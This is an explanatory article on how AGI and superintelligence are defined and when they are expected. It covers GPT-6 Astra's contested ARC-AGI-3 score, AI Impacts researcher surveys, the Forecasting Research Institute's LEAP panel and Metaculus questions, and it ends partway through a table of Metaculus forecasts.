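# When AGI and Superintelligence Are Expected, and Why Access to Early AGI May Be Restricted

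## What AGI, superintelligence and an arrival date mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either term, and existing systems are hard to classify. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI abilities are "spiky." He said the models are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but can still fall short on common sense.

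Published forecasts for AGI lie decades apart, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different milestones. Someone predicting the first machine that can do an ordinary employee's desk work will name an earlier year than someone predicting a machine that anyone can buy and that does every job better than any expert, for less money.

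### How the bar varies

The older definitions focus on flexibility. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, how quickly a system learns something new matters much more than what it already knows.

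OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this definition requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing each step. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft also set a financial condition, tying AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports collected in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). In April 2026 the two companies rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on technological progress.

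Small differences in the wording of a definition can change its expected date by years. Requiring AI to do "most" work sets a lower bar than requiring it to do "every" task, as a large survey of AI researchers does in defining high-level machine intelligence. Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. Nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable, so they count under OpenAI's Charter, but not under the version that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave earlier in 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expected AI to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, and put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way there.

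Definitions also differ in whom the machine has to outperform. One standard is an average office worker. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, sets a much higher standard for its "top-expert-dominating AI", which has to surpass the leading human experts in virtually every cognitive field. The last major variable is cost, because a system that can do a lawyer's work but charges ten times a lawyer's fee won't replace lawyers.

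A definition of AGI can also set the bar so low that hardly anyone else would accept it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said months before Astra that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, his working test was whether an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build Nvidia.

Definitions of ASI vary less in wording than definitions of AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says the term usually means AI that can do approximately everything better than you. People disagree mostly about how broad its abilities must be, though superhuman mathematics alone does not qualify.

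### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

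ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and win in as few moves as possible. People can solve every game in the set. Before launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to establish a human baseline.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two "harnesses", the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it retains from one step to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. With it, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and it scored 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With that harness, Astra reached 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, far above its best Standard result, so on this test retained memory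 made more difference than extra thinking.

OpenAI had argued for such a setup before Astra appeared. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning. The argument is fair, because a person playing a game also remembers what they have just tried. But the setup means that the 99.9% can't be compared with older scores. Many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done so too. The like-for-like jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Next Web adds that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, from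 30.2% to clearing every level. A near-perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of something new in Astra than it looks.

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where Astra fell well short.

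Astra did very well on the narrower measure of learning speed. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, however, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so one pass through the test cost as much as about 1,470 human attempts. That run would not count under a definition that requires AI to be cheaper than people.

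OpenAI's own Charter is harder to apply because the published scores are mostly shares of tasks completed, without a human comparison. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission proves nothing, as the newsletter concedes, but it leaves the Charter's claim without its most direct evidence. The Next Web reports that independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis showed a clear gain on long office projects and a loss of about the same size on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value.

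On 6 September Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). His reply rests on an argument he had made with Quattrociocchi and Capraro before Astra existed. They wrote that benchmarks measure performance on particular, often familiar tasks, while general intelligence means reliable competence on new ones, and that people who equate the two have changed what AGI means without saying so.

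Marcus is right that nobody can check a claim without a definition. His ten points can be checked, but they are demanding. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had earlier helped write a different definition. ARC-AGI-3 answers part of his older complaint because its games are designed to be unfamiliar, but it still uses games. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same interview that it was "sort of" here, or close, Information Age reported.

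### Four dates for one arrival

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as AGI, "arrival" could mean the day a company completes the system, the day its staff start using it, the day a few outsiders get access, or the day it goes on sale to the public.

Imagine that a company finishes an AGI in March 2029. It tells nobody, and uses the system for its own research until September. Then it gives access to fifty partners, and in June 2030 it releases the system to the public. Completion and first internal use both fall in March here, so the four events give three dates: March 2029, September 2029 and June 2030. Each is a true answer to "when did AGI arrive?", and fifteen months separate the earliest from the latest. Different kinds of forecast would record different ones:

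| Kind of forecast | Date it would record |
|---|---|
| A model of progress inside AI companies | March 2029 |
| A survey question about what machines are able to do | March 2029 |
| A prediction-platform question that needs a public test result | September 2029 if a partner publishes one, otherwise probably June 2030 |
| A question that waits until most of an expert panel agrees | Probably after June 2030 |
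| A forecast of effects on jobs and output | Mostly after June 2030 |

An executive who predicts AGI by a certain year usually means the March date. Brockman's remark about Astra, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes at length, was about when people would later judge that AGI "was created". A member of the public who hears the prediction is more likely to think of June. The survey also uses the March date, but nobody outside the company could have known in March that the event had happened, so a question that depends on public evidence would stay open for months after the true answer had become yes.

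Real releases are less clear-cut than the imagined one. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "over the coming days". Their version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI kept those abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The launch post does not give the date OpenAI finished the model, but Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, so a finished or nearly finished Astra existed for some time before any customer could use it.

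Mowshowitz lists other events that people date in AI timelines, including the first visible effect in the physical world, the point when humans no longer contribute meaningfully to AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. None of these has to coincide with a release.

### Medians and conditional forecasts

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the possible arrival dates and "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and it can be well after the single most likely year.

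Take an invented forecaster at the end of 2026 with the beliefs in the middle column:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Same chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2032 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2045 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 2099 | 80% | 100% |

Her median is the end of 2032, but she gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2029 and the same chance of not arriving this century. A headline that reduces her forecast to "AGI in 2032" omits both possibilities.

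The right-hand column is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes something is true, in this case that AGI arrives before 2100. To calculate it, she drops the 20% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive by then and divides the other figures by 0.8. If her probability for 2029 to 2032 is spread evenly over those years, her median becomes earlier, moving to 2031, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. A condition about policy can shift the numbers further. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a deliberate slowdown in AI development, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 30% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Her overall figure is the average, 20%, so a reader who sees only the 30% figure will think she is more confident of early AGI than she is.

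For a group, "median" usually means the middle answer. If three people's individual medians are 2028, 2032 and 2060, the group median is 2032 and the average is 2040.

Medians can also make small disagreements look large. In autumn 2026, after a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. The term means a system that could take over AI research, and his team made the forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, who covered the change, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". His median is therefore later than Lifland's, although their probabilities may differ by only a few percentage points.

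### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

Since autumn 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Axios reported on 22 September that President Trump wanted the term in official documents (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). By 30 September Trump had signed an order requiring it and given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

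The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory executive branch documents. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "Super Intelligence" and "SI" mean whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a program that recommends films.

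Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that the term could be confused with its scientific meaning, a machine better than humans at every conceivable task. According to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, doubted that the new usage would catch on and thought it exaggerates what current AI can do. Even if the public doesn't adopt it, a federal report on "super intelligence" may now be about an ordinary chatbot or a fraud filter, and an official announcement that America leads in "super intelligence" is not evidence that anyone has built ASI.

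## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 56-year gap between the answers is a reason to put little weight on either date.

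### Who answers, and what they answer

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her team invite every author they can reach from a set of leading conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 they invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 of the 1,634 replied (21%), according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). By 2023 they were inviting about 20,000 people from six venues, of whom 2,778 took part. For the fourth round, in December 2024, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses.

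The invitations are deliberately vague. In 2023 the team described the topic as "the future of AI progress", offered payment and sent many reminders, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) gives the full wording for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents are told to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". HLMI is a high bar because it includes physical work and cost. But the forecast date is when somebody could build such machines, which might be long before anyone sells them,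 and it leaves out the chance that a war or some other disaster halts research.

The other question is about full automation of labour, defined as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, is about what is feasible, whether or not it has been adopted.

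Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years until each. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and fill in the probabilities. A consistent person would express the same beliefs either way, but in 2023, those who filled in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. AI Impacts split the respondents at random, so the form of the question must explain most of the difference. Those who filled in probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

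### From thousands of answers to one date

To turn three points into a full forecast, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Statisticians often use this family of curves for waiting times. The probability of arrival starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers set how soon and how steeply it climbs. The team then averages everyone's curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that each of n people gives for arrival by year t, the group's curve is

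F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

"50% by 2042" means that the researchers' average probability of HLMI by 2042 is 50%. It doesn't mean that half of them expect HLMI by then, or that 2042 is the group's middle answer. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2042, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then.

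The fitted curves also add information that respondents didn't give. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent the view of a researcher who sees a real chance that HLMI will never come. Respondents who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead said nothing about 2116, the 2023 round's date for full automation, so that part of the forecast comes from the shape of the curve. Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 answers and released code that lets anyone try other ways of combining them, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

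Grace and colleagues caution that the margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because their answers had converged. With 1,714 people answering the HLMI question, the team could measure the average view quite precisely even though individuals still disagreed by many decades.

### How the dates have moved

In 1972 Donald Michie polled a lecture audience in London, and most of them expected human-level machines to take fifty years or longer, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The same paper describes a later survey with a median estimate of 2040, in which people from the AGI research community gave the earliest dates. Survey results can therefore depend on who is asked.

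The AI Impacts rounds are easier to compare with each other, because Grace's team has kept the questions almost identical:

| Round | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

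The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

The HLMI date barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that also found a 50% chance by 2060, using a slightly lower bar of "every or almost every task". It also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants, whose combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change may have been due to chance.

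The forecast date moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, and Grace and colleagues mention it among the events of what they call an eventful year. They tested whether the shift could be due to chance, using the respondents who filled in years, and found this very unlikely (p = 0.0001). The 2023 round also added four venues, but people from those venues held much the same views as those from the original two, so the wider invitation list probably didn't cause the change.

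Expectations about particular tasks moved much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the date was later in 2023 than it had been at first.

Fourteen months later, the forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The expected wait was then 18 years, down from 45 in 2016. The date moved by one year over the first six years, by thirteen over just more than a year, and then by these five, so the series gives no steady rate to extrapolate.

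### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines could then do every occupation too, so a consistent forecaster can't expect full automation later than HLMI. Yet in every round, researchers as a group have put full automation more than fifty years after HLMI. AI Impacts chooses at random who gets which question, so the gap doesn't come from more pessimistic researchers answering the question about full automation.

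Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. And before respondents estimate when full automation will happen, they have to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

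The second difference looks more important, since fear of a disruption to science could hardly explain a half-century gap on its own. Someone who has just tried to name the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may not think of one. If so, the later date reflects more careful thought about hard cases. But respondents could also have pictured a whole profession, with its licences and customers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

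Another result from 2023 fits better with the earlier date. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median time remaining was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This is weaker support than it seems, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, while a median describes an area in the middle.

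The 2023 survey alone gives 2040, 2047, 2057 and 2116 as dates for roughly the same event, depending on how the question was asked. The two forms of the HLMI question produce dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the much-discussed shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. News reports that cite only the HLMI date therefore give an early estimate, while those that cite only the full-automation date give a late one. Neither date is precise enough for a five-year difference to matter much.

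The change between survey rounds is more reliable than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers on HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

Summaries can add confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, correctly reports the 69-year gap in the 2023 round. But it describes HLMI as the ability to perform most human professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply.

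### Objections to the surveys

The most obvious criticism is that people who know how to build AI may not know how to predict its progress. The review adds that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so there is no way to check whose probabilities to trust. Grace accepts most of this. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and lists inconsistency first among the survey's weaknesses. She also notes that individual predictions differ so widely that most must be far off, though this doesn't show whether the average is accurate.

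Her defence is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI now or later is already guessing when AI will become powerful, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to run the surveys and to take the possibility of early HLMI seriously, but it does little to support 2042 over 2035 or 2060.

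Critics also worry about who chooses to reply. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that a response rate of around 10% is normal for a mailing of this size, but a normal rate can still produce a skewed sample. Her evidence about the people who did reply is more useful. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit out of annoyance at the questions. Most of her argument concerns the questions about extinction, but she did find one bias that affects dates. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

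The shortage of respondents from leading AI companies could matter more. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, and AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at those companies. The study didn't measure HLMI dates, but the difference suggests that including more company researchers would make the survey's date earlier. Those researchers see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also work for companies whose value depends on rapid progress, so their earlier dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

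The answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a second press account, also records the delay. In an October 2025 FAQ, Grace promised the results "soon" and wrote that journal publication is slow and that AI surveys are more interesting early. She is right, and this counts against her own fourth round. None of the 1,580 respondents had seen a model from 2025 or 2026. Given how far the date moved after a single eventful year, 2042 is best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

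### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report with a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods, so a respondent could expect AGI within ten years and still think that it would take a new idea. Critics of the AI industry nevertheless often quote the figure as a forecast that AGI is far away.

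AI systems have changed a lot since then. Many sceptics had argued that language models fail on unfamiliar problems, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that argument for the AAAI answer. But it's unclear what would refute the answer, since people could reasonably disagree about whether letting a model keep its earlier reasoning between moves is scaling or a new method.

The news site Cybernews ran a small, more recent poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, questioning 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer falls in the three-to-five-year group, or roughly 2029 to 2031, more than ten years earlier than the HLMI date from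 AI Impacts.

Much of that difference probably comes from how Cybernews defined AGI: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The definition didn't require physical work, low cost or superiority at everything. The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 people at random, the margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about ten percentage points either way.

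Among respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% said a breakthrough was needed, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The difference between the 52.4% and AAAI's 76% doesn't show that scepticism has fallen, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The poll's results are also inconsistent, since more respondents said that AGI already exists than said that current methods are enough to build it.

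## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and the general public

AI Impacts surveys many researchers at intervals of a year or more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, sends new questions to a standing panel about once a month. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so quoting it alone makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

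### The LEAP panel

The panel's full name is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts are AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. In its first waves they included 68 economists, 54 of them professors, and 119 people who work on AI policy at organisations such as RAND and Brookings. The Institute also questions 60 superforecasters, who predicted geopolitical events very accurately in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. It weights the public's answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for the fact that many of the public respondents had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies.

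LEAP's experts are a more mixed group than the AI Impacts sample, in which everyone has published AI research. Many study what AI does to the economy or how governments should handle it. That background should help more with questions about whole occupations than with questions about how quickly models will improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on which expert to trust.

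The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people did those tasks in 2025.
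- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post defines the threshold differently, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone who relies on the footnote will overstate what the panel was predicting.

Panelists also estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than the chance of AGI itself. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement. It could easily come later than the system itself, because informed people can disagree for a long time about a model that is already on sale, as they have over GPT-6 Astra.

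### An overall date from the panel's answers

The Institute reports the years by which the experts see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, all on the assumption that the panel does agree before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives rough overall figures:

| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
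| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That level is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters also said 80% but had a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

These products are approximate, because the median of a group's answers to one question and its median on another may come from different people. Take three invented experts:

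| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the last column, which gives these experts' beliefs about 2050, is 27%. The two figures would match if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, with those most confident of AGI this century also expecting it soonest. Real experts probably come close to that pattern, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

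LEAP's date is surprisingly late, some fifteen years after the 2042 date that the AI Impacts survey gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI is the harder milestone because LEAP's excludes physical work and allows failure on one task in ten and a fivefold cost. LEAP's experts also answered well over a year after the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

Part of the gap must come from differences in who was asked and how their answers were combined, but the wording of the questions may matter more. LEAP asks about every desk occupation, and when AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed about every occupation, they gave 2098. LEAP's question also adds time for commercial release and for a panel to reach agreement.

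Another of the panel's answers supports this reading. The Institute asked where AI will stand in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 9 or 10. They therefore think this is more likely than LEAP's panelists agreeing by 2040 that AGI exists, which has a probability of just over 20% in the table above. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident experts can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Still, "2050" clearly doesn't mean that the panel expects little to happen before then.

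*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also criticizes how the Institute worded and reported another question, about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, and the Institute reported these percentages as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ widely. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" and be reported as giving that scenario a 20% chance.

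That objection is sound, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the AGI question, which asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is a probability, but it concerns the panel's future opinion, so someone who expects AGI soon could still give a low number if they doubt that people will agree.

### How the panel's short-range forecasts have fared

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but LEAP also asks about the near future. The clearest case is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours of software work. The panel predicted the record at the end of the year and the date when a model would reach eight hours:

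| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and came within half an hour of the other two.

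The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown. An increase from 3.4 hours to eight is about one and a quarter doublings, and their dates imply it would take at least three years, even though the record had just doubled in a single step. Such a slowdown is possible, but the experts would need a reason to expect it so soon.

The miss fits a pattern: Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. This may be a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but nobody can say by how much. METR's tasks are pieces of software work, while LEAP's definition covers every desk job in the economy, so a group can underestimate progress on METR's tasks and still be roughly right about when AI will meet LEAP's definition.

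LEAP has published AGI dates only from its spring survey, so its data can't yet show whether its experts are changing their minds about AGI. The Richter scale question is the closest substitute, because the Institute had also asked it nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, the superforecasters' by 0.39 to 7.89 and the public's by 0.07 to 7.25. These changes are small given how much models improved over those nine months, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

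Two later waves gave no new date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June about catastrophes and other harm. The next survey, which ran until 7 July, asked about health and wealth under slow and rapid AI progress. Its results, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, help explain why the panel sounds calmer than AI companies. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and saw only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be more than double the recent rate, but far below the explosive growth some people expect to follow AGI.

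### Metaculus

Anyone can register and forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community prediction. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the prediction reflects news much sooner than a survey that takes two years to appear. Claims about AGI forecasts on "prediction sites" usually come from two Metaculus questions, each with well over a thousand forecasters.

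Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower bar. A single system has to do four things:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for human in a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
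- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms of its first level.

Employers would not pay for these abilities. Metaculus previously titled the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so a few years ago it used "AGI" for the standard it now calls "weakly general".

The second question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and its tests are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it and may send images and audio as well as text. It must do well on exam questions from dozens of subjects and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at job-interview level. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. The robot test makes this standard stricter than LEAP's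 in one respect, because a system that could do all office work but couldn't build the car would fail.

The dates below are community medians, with the middle half of the probability in brackets where it is known:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
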